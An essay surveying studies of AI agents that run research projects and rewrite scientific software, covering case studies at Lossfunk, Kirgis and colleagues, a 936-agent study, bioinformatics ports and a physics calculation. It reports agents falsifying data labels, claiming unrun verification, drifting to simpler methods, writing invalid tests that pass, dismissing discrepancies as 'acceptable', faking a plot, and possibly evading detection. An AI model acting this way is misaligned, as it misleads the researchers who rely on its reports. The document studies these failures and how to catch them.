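Greenblatt calls this behaviour misalignment in a "mundane behavioral sense", a claim about how agents act that does not require a hidden plan. He disputes the view, which he finds especially common among AI company employees, that current models genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do.

In the replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of one of these companies who sometimes describes current AIs as "pretty aligned" praised the essay and did not dispute its particular claims. They objected mainly to what they saw as a missing mood. The disagreement is therefore partly about what should count as misalignment. The discussion also covers the more specific charge that models "training-game", meaning they work out how training rewards them and act to get a high reward.

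*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that the behaviours on Greenblatt's list look more like reflexes than like the pursuit of reward. A model that oversold its work to please the user should stop once the user made it clear that this was unwelcome, but according to the essay, making this clear has little effect. If that is right, an agent may falsely write "all tests pass" out of habit, without pursuing a goal.

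Bai and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for ordinary error. The agent that used only 20 examples in the acronym project got a lower correlation than it would have with the full dataset, so the undisclosed shortcut made its result look worse. They suspect that some unjustified conclusions come from memory, as when an agent "confirms" a published finding it saw in training. Tan attributes the empty validation check to agents not understanding what validation is. Such an agent could sincerely report that it had validated its circuit.

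Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for other cases. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 attempts. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, and when a person asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated false claims or withheld a correction. In 20,000 further attempts, the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified no labels, compared with about 34 cases expected at its earlier rate. Explaining the harm seems to have changed its behaviour.

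The direction of the errors could help separate the two readings. Honest mistakes should sometimes make an agent's work look worse than it is, as in the acronym project, while a tendency to oversell should mostly make it look better. An audit would have to count both kinds of error to test this, because a checklist designed to catch overclaiming will mostly find overclaiming.

If false reports are mainly errors, their lower rate in recent models is simply good news. The lower rate is harder to interpret if models may be hiding misbehaviour. METR considers it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported it. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning already reveals less about its misbehaviour than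 GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An auditor can compare a report with the code and output files without relying on that reasoning, provided that the agent cannot alter the files first.

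## Case studies of research projects run by agents

Case studies follow an agent through a whole project, from the research question to the paper, and record what it did when it ran into trouble. Auditing a finished report can show whether its claims are true, but it seldom shows when the work went wrong. Each case study takes people days or weeks to run and read, so there are few of them, and they can't show how common a failure is.

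### Four attempts at Lossfunk

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at Lossfunk, an AI research lab, to have agents produce a machine-learning paper with as little human help as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas by combining pairs of published papers, turned each idea into hypotheses and a step-by-step plan, and later judged the results. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the code, ran the experiments on rented cloud computers and drafted the paper. The agents used a separate folder for each idea as their shared memory.

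The researchers started from more than 135 papers and chose four ideas after asking the source papers' authors how good and feasible the ideas were.

| Idea | Outcome | Main failures recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Getting agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners | Failed while running the experiments | Implementation drift, outdated habits from training data |
| Planning with a world model in an unpredictable environment | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift, poor experimental design |
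| Training a world model with a different objective | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift, outdated habits from training data |
| Detecting jailbreaks with semantic entropy | Accepted at a conference | Outdated habits from training data, lost context |

The fourth project found that semantic entropy is a poor detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary in meaning. The project's paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, which *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first conference where AI agents serve as both primary authors and reviewers. The conference received 315 submissions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*.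 AI reviewers cut these to 80, and human reviewers then helped the organisers choose 48. Trehan and Chopra count only 254 of the submissions as valid, which gives an acceptance rate of about 19%.

Three AI reviewers gave the paper scores of 4, 6 and 4, and a human reviewer gave it 4, a borderline accept. It also passed the conference's audit of its code, which is probably better evidence than the scores. But some of the experiment's output was too broken or uniform to be informative, and no agent flagged this until a person intervened. People also worked with Claude Code to edit the paper, partly to tone down the claims in the draft.

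### How the world-model experiment changed

The second project in the table is the clearest example of an agent running a different experiment from the one in its plan. The plan was to combine a planner, which searches through possible sequences of actions, with an existing world model called STORM. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to an action. The new idea was to feed the planner's errors back into the world model during training, so that it would learn to make predictions useful for planning.

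Claude Code wrote the combined system and started to train it. Training was slow, and the session hit the limits of both the cloud service and Claude Code with only 1% of the training steps complete. The agent treated the slowness as an error to fix. It said it would rewrite the training script around a simpler actor-critic method, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It described this method as far more efficient and in line with current research. The new script was easier to run, but a score from it could not show whether the original idea worked.

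Trehan and Chopra use the term "implementation drift" for an agent's gradual replacement of the specified method with a simpler one. The result still superficially resembles the intended experiment. In their projects, drift usually began when the agent met a technical obstacle and simplified the method instead of finding the cause.

The agent was right that something had to change. The plan allowed six hours on one GPU, which leaves 3.6 minutes for each 1% of the training steps, and Trehan and Chopra judge that the experiment was never feasible within that limit. An expert had raised concerns about the amount of computation, but the planning agent did not address them. It had also set a depth parameter to 50,000, which added computation without any scientific value. Lowering that number would at least have kept the method that the experiment was meant to test. A message that training had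 reached 1% and could not finish in time would have been more useful than a working script for a different method.

The other world-model project went similarly. When the code for its baseline, a system called Dreamer, had an error, the agent repeatedly simplified the code instead of debugging it. This plan was also wrong from the start, because it assumed a fixed dataset, whereas Dreamer collects new data as it learns. The agent could not have followed the plan and obtained a valid baseline. When an agent departs from its instructions, researchers should therefore check whether it was possible to follow them.

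The agent switched to something simpler, or to a "sample" or "test" mode, when training was slow, when it had to rewrite a baseline, and when it had to fit complex code into a limited output length. Each shortcut then caused failures in later steps that depended on it.

Claude Code also had a habit that made faults harder to locate. It often used commands and software libraries that were common in its training data but out of date, even when instructed in the plan to look up the current version. When something later failed, it tended to blame the library imports and go back to the old versions, insisting that these were correct. This undid a correct setting, and an agent that always suspects the same part of the code may never check the part that is wrong.

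### Losing track of a long project

As the projects went on, the coding agent lost track of earlier decisions, settings and completed work. This was worst when it implemented baselines, which have many settings. The planning files specified these settings, but the agent often declared its own values in each new script, with a comment beside them. Trehan and Chopra found it hard to tell afterwards what conditions each experiment had run under.

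This can spoil a comparison even if every script is correct. If one script trains the baseline for 50 passes through the data and another trains the new method for 100, the new method may do better only because it trained for longer. A reader would have to open both scripts to notice the difference.

The agent also misremembered functions it had written at the start of a project, so different scripts calculated the same metric in different ways. When writing the paper, it relied on the most recent files and neglected the original idea and hypotheses, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no reason for doing them.

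Christopher Meiklejohn, an experienced systems researcher, found the same gap between plan and code when he used an autonomous agent to develop SetScope, a tool that tells fans of the band Goose which song they are hearing at a live show. In one research notebook, the agent explicitly rejected a rule for cutting recordings into 90-second segments, then used that rule in its first implementation. The central claim of an earlier notebook failed on recordings held back for testing. Meiklejohn discarded both notebooks, although they had clean code and persuasive charts.

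Meiklejohn had worked from the agent's reports because, in his view, a system is not autonomous if a person must reconstruct every run by hand. He later tested SetScope without relying on those reports, by running it in August 2026 during a concert that took place after he and the agent had developed it. SetScope named the right song at least once in 10 of 12 performances, missed the other two, and wrongly switched songs three times. He is right not to call this an accuracy score, because the record of the evening is incomplete and a program that guesses often enough will sometimes name the right song. This is one person's account of one project, but he had little reason to invent two failures of his own.

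### Summaries that hid failures and a baseline that did not work

At Lossfunk, the agents consistently reported success despite clear failures. Trehan and Chopra traced part of this to the files that the evaluating agent read. Claude Code wrote a report after each experiment, and the evaluating agent judged the experiment from that report without examining the raw logs. If the report led with an encouraging number and left out a sign of failure, the evaluating agent could not detect the failure. The next agent used the evaluation to outline the paper, and the drafts claimed to make "seminal contributions" or to be the first paper in a field.

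Two agents can agree on a false conclusion that neither has checked. The second agent appears to be an independent reviewer, but it has only the first agent's account.

In another case, an agent tested its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below the published level. For example, if a published method scores 80 points, the agent's version of it scores 4 and the new method scores 8, the agent could truthfully report that the new method doubled the baseline's score. But a baseline that weak almost certainly contains a fault, which the new method may share or may have escaped. Either way, the comparison does not show which method is better. Checking the baseline against a published score, when one exists, takes almost no effort and is best done before running anything else.

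### Lossfunk's remedies

Trehan and Chopra changed their procedure as these problems appeared. To keep settings from changing, they put them all in one configuration file and told the agent to consult it in every task. To avoid losing decisions, they had Claude Code end each session by logging the work it had completed, the choices it had made and why, and the exact files it had changed. Each session added a new entry, and the agent could not delete or summarise old ones. They excluded plans for next steps so that the log recorded only actions already taken.

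To limit drift, the researchers had the agent generate the files, test them for errors, and only then start the experiment. Separating these steps lets a person or another agent compare the code with the plan before a long run begins. The researchers also asked the agent to run small-scale tests before the full run, save checkpoints, and keep detailed logs of important metrics. A job that reaches a time limit can resume from a checkpoint, which removes one reason to replace the method.

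For evaluation, they recommend a program that reads the raw logs and statistics directly. If a language model has to evaluate the results, they recommend strict instructions to use the raw output and ignore summaries. They also prepared several hypotheses for each idea, so that one failed experiment would not force them to abandon the idea.

These measures are sensible, but how well they work is unknown. Most of them are instructions in a file, and Claude Code sometimes ignored that file when it installed libraries. As the session logs grew, managing all the files also became a problem. A script that refuses to start unless the settings match the configuration file would be harder for an agent to overlook than an instruction to read that file.

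Trehan and Chopra did not test their remedies separately, so they can't tell which changes, if any, account for the one success. The successful idea also differed from the others. It required running existing language models and analysing their answers, whereas the two world-model projects required complicated training. Trehan and Chopra say each idea had a single implementation run, but their summary lists two runs for two of the ideas. Either way, four ideas in three areas of machine learning are too few to estimate how often drift occurs, and Trehan and Chopra recorded the failures by observation without counting them.

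### Two research questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents questions from two good unpublished papers. The agents therefore could not fail by choosing a poor question, as agents could at Lossfunk, and they could not find the answers online. The papers' own authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

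One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far a researcher can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a tabular model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can run models from different companies. The agent had $3,000 of model credit, a separate GPU budget and five days, which the researchers extended to six. It could check its time and spending at any point and delegate work to subagents, one of which acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper.

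The authors graded the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, one of the graders, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both graders criticised the choice of data and the writing, but they found a few minor results interesting and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with scripts to reproduce every result. In one run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. The only technical obstacle that needed a person was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors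 they could not resolve.

### Honest work that stopped too soon

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw messages and all their saved code, and found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting data to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents instead gave up attractive claims when their results contradicted them. The personas agent dropped its initial positive claim when an early test found no effect. It later compared its method with a rival under the same training budget, and reported the result even though it overturned the paper's main claim.

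The other agent repeated its experiments on a second model for tables, and the result seemed to reverse its negative finding. A positive result would have been easier to publish, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Its subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the problem each time. It had specific instructions to double-check their work. The planners in Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' code-reading study may have lacked such instructions.

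These agents' main failing was giving up on ideas too early. In pilot runs, agents had committed to an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues told these agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. It had intended to evaluate three methods, but tested one, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally new one.

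Many of these rejections rested on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. Such tests are often underpowered, meaning they have a poor chance of detecting a real effect. By the formula for seeds given earlier, comparing two methods with five runs each has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. An agent that drops an idea after one such test would discard about two thirds of the good ideas with an effect of that size. The agents also began with their most ambitious hypotheses, so dropping ideas this way left them with the least interesting ones.

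The second agent reported its data honestly, but its conclusion was much stronger than the evidence. After its six approaches failed, it argued that a detector of the kind it had looked for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own referee had already objected that six failed statistics do not establish that no statistic would work.

The referee rejected every draft in about fifteen rounds of review, and many of its criticisms matched those of the human graders. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started again with better data. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a referee that rejects everything would have done equally well. The reviews therefore don't show that agents can judge research better than they can do it.

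Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before its deadline, shortly after its referee rejected the paper again. Both agents also ignored explicit instructions. Their papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them from the conference, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early in their runs but later disregarded them, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute to context lost in compaction.

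The scaffold may also have contributed to the faults. The OpenClaw bug forced the researchers to reset the agent's session five times in the personas run and 14 times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The two papers still had similar faults, which suggests that resets were not the main cause, but two runs are too few to be sure.

### The check with GPT-5.6 Sol

To test whether the results depended on OpenClaw or Claude, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time and model budget. The agent again ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative finding. One clear improvement was that it found a real dataset whose contents had shifted, whereas the OpenClaw agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

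The GPT-5.6 Sol agent managed its budget badly in a different way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours of the allotted time left. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-5.6 Sol is more persistent than Claude. In the Codex version, an outer loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped early with time and money left, and gave it a new review to respond to, whereas the OpenClaw agents could stop by declaring that they had finished.

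The check makes it less likely that a fault in one scaffold explains the result, but it was a single run on one question. The graders of the original two papers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs. They have published the reviews, and the logs for one of the papers, so others can check. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to present a lack of progress as a negative finding.

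### A false report and an unfinished search

The failures at Lossfunk and in the later study by Kirgis and colleagues call for different checks. At Lossfunk, the agents' reports described failed experiments as successes, which a researcher can catch by comparing the reports with the raw logs. In the later study, the final reports were largely accurate about the work. At the original deadline, the agents wrote that their own referee still rated the papers below the standard for acceptance, and they listed what they would do with more time. A researcher who checked every number in these papers would have found few errors, and would have needed to ask which experiments were missing.

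The second problem is less dangerous because the reader can see the weakness in the report. It still does harm when the question matters, since a promising idea may be dropped from a project after one weak test and honestly recorded as a failure.

Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that newer agents have become more honest. The Lossfunk and Kirgis studies can't confirm this because they used different scaffolds as well as different models. At Lossfunk the agents invented their own questions and had little computing time, whereas Kirgis and colleagues supplied good questions and far more resources than the agents used. Their main agent was also told to double-check results, and a referee repeatedly rejected its work. Any of these differences could reduce false reports without a change in the model. A fair test would run an old and a new model on the same questions with the same scaffold,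 and compare their reports with the logs.

### The 936-agent study

A much larger project, completed in November 2026, let agents check one another. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and more than 40 co-authors, describes it. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks on alphaXiv, a platform for sharing and discussing preprints. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data, mostly on language models small enough for others to rerun the experiments.

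CafeF's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, notes that the preprint has not yet passed peer review and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people intervened. This makes the agents' independence less certain than the counts of their output.

In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* quotes one correction that begins "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". This is encouraging, but the count does not include wrong claims that nobody corrected. The incentives may have helped, since the community came to give negative results the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of the 936 studies reported support for their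 main hypothesis.

The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. A reader who doubts a number can open the file and recalculate it. Other agents did this for a selection of headline findings and reproduced every claim they tested.

Like the log in the classifier example, such a ledger would reveal the missing seeds but not the inflated 82%. Readers can use it to check that an agent did not invent or miscopy a number, but the data behind that number may still be unsound.

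### What reviewers missed until they used the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as authors, editors and referees. It carried out 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Maier reports that when its referees saw only the text of a paper, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If a journal received equal numbers of each, about 52% of these objections (11 of 21) would be to faulty drafts. The referees could not distinguish the corrected versions, which disclosed their limitation, from the drafts that concealed it.

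Reading the code was much more productive. When the referees ran out of credit, the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, the code replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

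Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent examined its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. The leak is the same kind of fault as the overlap in the classifier example.

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the authors had deposited. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). Several criticisms may concern the same paper, so these figures don't mean that half the studies were wrong. A script written to test a criticism can also contain an error. But a referee who had only the text could not have known which major criticisms would overturn a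 conclusion, and the minor ones deserved testing too.

The agents were weaker at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated the lack of significance as proof that no effect existed. Nguyen found the same mistake in the paper about tables. The agents' journal also flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions.

This seems to conflict with the study's comparison between agents and people. Two Gemini models read 202 of the agents' papers and matching human preprints, with authorship hidden. They scored the agents' papers 2.08 points higher on a ten-point scale for how well the claims fitted the evidence. But these judges read only the text, and in a separate check, all 21 configurations of text-only judges failed a simple test with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first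 laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The findings from code and data deserve more weight than these scores.

Even an audit that recalculates results from output files can miss faults in the data those files contain. In one of the studies, the agents sent too many requests to a model, and the server rejected thousands of them. The agents plotted these rate-limit errors as a "collapse" in a system's ability to improve itself. Recalculating the plot would have produced the same collapse, because the errors were recorded in the output files. To find the fault, somebody had to open the files and see that the missing answers were error messages.

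## Scientists' reports from rebuilding and checking scientific code

Scientists who use an agent to rebuild an existing program can run the new version and the trusted original, which programmers call a reference implementation, on the same data and compare the results. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects accounts of eight projects in which agents maintained, sped up or rewrote scientific software, mostly for biology. OpenAI published it with academic partners in July 2026. The people who did the work wrote the accounts, and several explain in detail how they found the agents' mistakes.

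### Rewriting the STAR aligner

STAR is a program that finds where short sequences from a cell's RNA, called reads, belong in a reference genome. Many laboratories depend on STAR, which has more than 20,000 lines of code, but its developers no longer seem to maintain it. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute of Medical Research and his collaborators used Claude Code to write a replacement, rustar-aligner, in the programming language Rust.

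People chose the program's architecture and testing method, and the agent wrote the code from scratch. To measure progress, the team ran the new program and STAR on the same reads with the same settings and compared five fields of the output, including each read's position and the program's confidence in it. They excluded differences due to chance, such as those that arise when a read fits two places equally well and STAR picks the main one partly at random.

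Agreement stalled at about 90%. Several bugs were stacked on top of one another, so any single change made a test result worse, and the agent then undid it. The same can happen when two faults offset each other. The team told the agent in its standing instructions to work through such setbacks, but it kept reverting its changes.

The agent also mistakenly based decisions about short reads on blocks of STAR's code that are active only when a user builds the program for long reads. These blocks never ran in the version the agent was copying.

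Progress resumed when the team let the agent edit STAR as well as the new program. The agent added commands to both that printed intermediate values, so it could follow one read through the two programs and see where they diverged. If both programs find the same candidate positions for a read but score them differently, the fault must be in the scoring, or in something the scoring depends on, even if other bugs affect later steps. The overall agreement rate cannot locate a fault because it combines the effects of every bug.

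Tracing also exposed the inactive code, because editing it didn't change the output and the agent had to look elsewhere. Another recurring fault was the use of "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than". The two conditions differ only when the values being compared are equal, so the error rarely affected the output. Wu and colleagues found a similar boundary error in their agent's analysis of eye patients.

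The agent could do the tracing, but people had to recognise that it was necessary. They also had to accept worse test results for a while, assuming that agreement would recover once the remaining bugs were fixed. In a test with 10,000 yeast reads, agreement eventually reached 99.815% for single reads and 99.883% for paired reads (two reads from the ends of the same fragment). Each program could place every read that the other could.

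### What the yeast test leaves out

Fewer than 20 reads in 10,000 still disagree. Another of the projects used a dataset of 186 million paired reads, where the same rate would affect about 218,000 reads. The differences might be harmless if they are scattered across the genome, but if they are concentrated in particular genes, they could distort the results for those genes.

Such a small test may miss rare faults. A fault that affects one read in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring in a sample of 10,000. Yeast is also a fairly easy case, because its genome is small and few of its genes contain introns, the stretches that a cell cuts out of RNA. STAR has to recognise these cuts, and human data would test this much more thoroughly.

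The comparison covered only five fields. When the team tried rustar-aligner in a standard RNA analysis pipeline, three more faults appeared. The program counted unplaced reads in the wrong categories. It left out some information about paired reads, which made the next program's estimates of gene activity less accurate. It also added 33 to every quality score, which is normal in text files of reads but wrong in the format that STAR writes. This doubled the reported average score.

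None of these faults involved the five fields, so they could not have lowered the agreement rate. The pipeline revealed them because other programs depended on the missing or incorrect values.

### Bugs in the test

A failed check can also mean that the check is wrong. HelixForge, a program from the company MinosAI, inserts known mutations into real DNA reads. Scientists can then test whether mutation-detection software finds them. Mamad Ahangari and two colleagues built HelixForge with GPT-5.5 Pro and Codex.

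DNA has two strands, and reads that show a real mutation should come from both in roughly equal numbers. An early audit wrongly reported an imbalance in HelixForge's output because the audit used only some of the reads (downsampling). The agents then changed the code that inserts mutations, which hadn't caused the imbalance.

Small samples can easily cause this kind of alarm. Suppose, as an invented example, that an audit keeps eight reads for each mutation and reports a problem if at least seven come from the same strand. With perfectly balanced strands, the probability of a false alarm is:

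2 × (8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 18 / 256 ≈ 7%

In a set of 105 mutations, the number MinosAI used in its benchmark, about seven would fail the audit by chance. An agent could prevent these failures by forcing a more even balance between the strands, but this would make the data less realistic. It would be better to run the audit on real mutations in unedited reads. If it flags those too, the fault is probably in the audit.

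A faulty test can also pass incorrect code. While building svb, a data-compression library, Ferguson's agent repeatedly replaced the specified method with a simpler one that was wrong. It then wrote plausible but invalid tests, which passed. Ferguson caught these substitutions by reading the code after each round of changes.

In another of Ferguson's projects, a plotting library called kuva, the agent would declare a plot correct even when its labels overlapped or part of it was upside down. He had every test draw a plot, and people inspected more than 900 of the plots by eye. That takes considerable work, but tests of the numbers alone would have missed these errors.

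### Differences that agents called acceptable

Philip Ewels of the company Seqera used agents to combine 15 tools that check the quality of RNA data into one program, RustQC. On a dataset of 186 million reads, it cut processing time from more than 15 hours to under 15 minutes. The first version took days to write, but Ewels needed another month to make its output match that of the original tools.

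Most of the agent's errors were small differences in numbers or formatting, and almost none were crashes. Ewels reports that the agent had nearly always detected these differences. It didn't hide them, but it drifted from its instructions to complete the task and called them "acceptable" or "scientifically valid", using its own standard instead of the user's.

Some differences are acceptable. Adding the same numbers in a different order may change the last digit of the result, which rarely matters. But a changed default setting can produce an equally small difference on one dataset and a large one on the next. Somebody therefore has to find the cause of a difference, because its size does not show whether it is harmless.

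Ewels never relied on the model to check its own output. He ran the full RNA pipeline with the original tools and again with RustQC, and compared the values, columns, headers and filenames. He used public data from several organisms because many edge cases appeared only in real datasets of realistic size. Ferguson had to read the svb code line by line, but Ewels did not do this for RustQC. Skipping that step may have been safer for Ewels because he controlled the comparison, whereas Ferguson's agent wrote its own tests.

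Other contributors set numerical limits before they evaluated a change. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes. Early proposals saved time by doing fewer rounds of error correction or by fixing the size of data structures to suit the small development dataset. Shringarpure rejected any version whose score for the order of the reads differed from the original program's by more than 10⁻¹². The best version within this limit was 25.1% faster on simulated data but only 14.7% faster on real human data.

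Ewels and the HelixForge team also made their programs stop with an error on cases the programs could not handle. Early versions of HelixForge did not fully handle overlapping edits and produced genomes that looked plausible but were wrong. Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025) likewise recommends that a scientific program halt at the first sign of unexpected input.

### Two agents as author and reviewer

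MHCflurry is a neural network that predicts which fragments of a protein a cell will display to the immune system. Its code depended on an ageing machine-learning library, TensorFlow, and several attempts to move it to PyTorch had failed. Between January and March 2026, Alex Rubinsteyn, Sergey Feldman and Timothy O'Donnell used Claude Code and Codex to move it, and the agents changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files.

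At first the team used only Claude Code. When subtle numerical errors persisted, they added Codex as a reviewer, and the two agents swapped roles whenever progress stalled. Many of the errors came from operations that looked identical in the two libraries but had different defaults, such as how they handle the input's edges, so a reviewer comparing the code by eye could easily miss them.

The team compared predictions from the old and new versions for 315 combinations of protein fragment and immune-system gene variant, and the values agreed within a small tolerance. Both versions loaded the same trained weights, so random seeds did not affect the comparison, and even a small difference was informative. This test cannot show that the new training code works correctly, because the old code had trained those weights.

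Rubinsteyn and colleagues conclude that two agents are better than one because the agents' reviews caught different errors. Their experience supports this, but they had no comparison project with one agent working for the same amount of time, and people questioned and checked the agents' work throughout. Sometimes a review led the other agent to add unnecessary code, which introduced more bugs.

At Lossfunk, a second agent approved failed experiments after reading only the first agent's reports. The MHCflurry agents reviewed code, and people had given them a numerical target that neither agent could meet by writing a favourable report. The code review and the target may have mattered as much as having two agents.

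An earlier attempt suggests that better models helped too. In 2025, Feldman spent a week on the same task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, using the aider scaffold, and gave up after converting one component. He now thinks the task was practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5 or an equivalent model, because the earlier models' errors compounded too quickly.

### A working port with faulty extensions

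The eight accounts include one project that began as a port and then added methods that the original package lacked. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to rewrite bayesm, a package of statistical models often used to study consumer choices. These models estimate unknown quantities, called parameters, by drawing many random samples, so two correct programs will not give identical results. Bai and Ho therefore compared the averages:

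gap = |new average − original average| / standard deviation of the original samples

They accepted the new version if every gap was at most 0.25. The basic rewrite met this limit in all their tests and ran at least twice as fast. But in the main test on a single processor thread, the largest gap rose from 0.177 to 0.237 when they doubled the number of samples. Chance differences usually shrink with more samples, so this increase is worth checking.

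The agents then added two samplers, HMC and NUTS, which should take larger steps for parameters with a wider range of plausible values. The agents' code took smaller steps for them instead. The samplers still passed tests on one model because its parameters all had similar ranges, so each step was wrong by about the same factor and an automatic adjustment corrected for it. On another model, where one parameter's range was about nine times as wide as the others', neither sampler gave reliable results.

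A second fault biased NUTS's estimate of how parameters vary, but the comparison of averages did not reveal it. Bai and Ho found it with simulation-based calibration, which does not require a reference implementation. They repeated these steps hundreds of times for each model:

1. Draw a true value for each parameter from the model's starting assumptions.
2. Simulate data using those values.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
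4. Record where each true value ranks among the samples.

If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely, but here some ranks occurred much more often than others. After the researchers fixed the fault, the ranks were consistent with a correct sampler.

The other extension copied a method called HART from an existing package. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of the 14 averages were outside the accepted limit. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it can be perfect even if every number in one set is half what it should be. The original shrinks estimates towards zero by an amount that depends on the scale of each coefficient, but the agents had replaced this with one fixed amount.

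The basic rewrite caused much less trouble than the extensions. This is some of the best evidence in the collection that a complete reference implementation helps, because the same researchers worked on both. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the extensions were probably harder to write and HART had an original version that the agents could have compared with theirs.

### Accounts from physics

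Physicists can often check a new calculation against special cases with known answers, even when there is no earlier program to compare it with. In *Vibe physics*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, Harvard professor Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes using such checks while supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

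The calculation concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. Standard approximations fail at one point in its distribution, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz gave Claude only text instructions and did not edit any files. Claude, GPT and Gemini had together drawn up a plan of 102 tasks.

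Claude reported that it was ready for the second stage after completing seven of the 14 tasks in the first stage. Within days it had produced a professional-looking draft whose plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors.

One plot was supposed to show the uncertainty from three sources, but Claude left out one source because it made the uncertainty look too large, then smoothed the curve. The result was misleading, and Schwartz calls it faking. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the misleading one, so even an expert could not have relied on the plot's appearance to detect the problem.

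The most serious error was in the central formula, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice the error immediately and needed hours to confirm it. The error was much harder for both of them to find than to fix. Once Schwartz told Claude which part to derive again, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results that depended on it.

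Claude often wrote that it had verified a result when it had not, and it did not know which checks to use. Schwartz told it to run several that are standard in the field, such as confirming that the new formula reduces to known results in certain limits. Each check took Claude about five minutes and revealed some bugs. But one simplified formula gave the expected result in such a limit only because one of its factors equals 1 there, so a formula can pass this kind of check and still be wrong everywhere else.

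Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught some of one another's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. In a few cases, all three missed the same terms. Schwartz took agreement among the models as a good sign but still checked the calculations himself.

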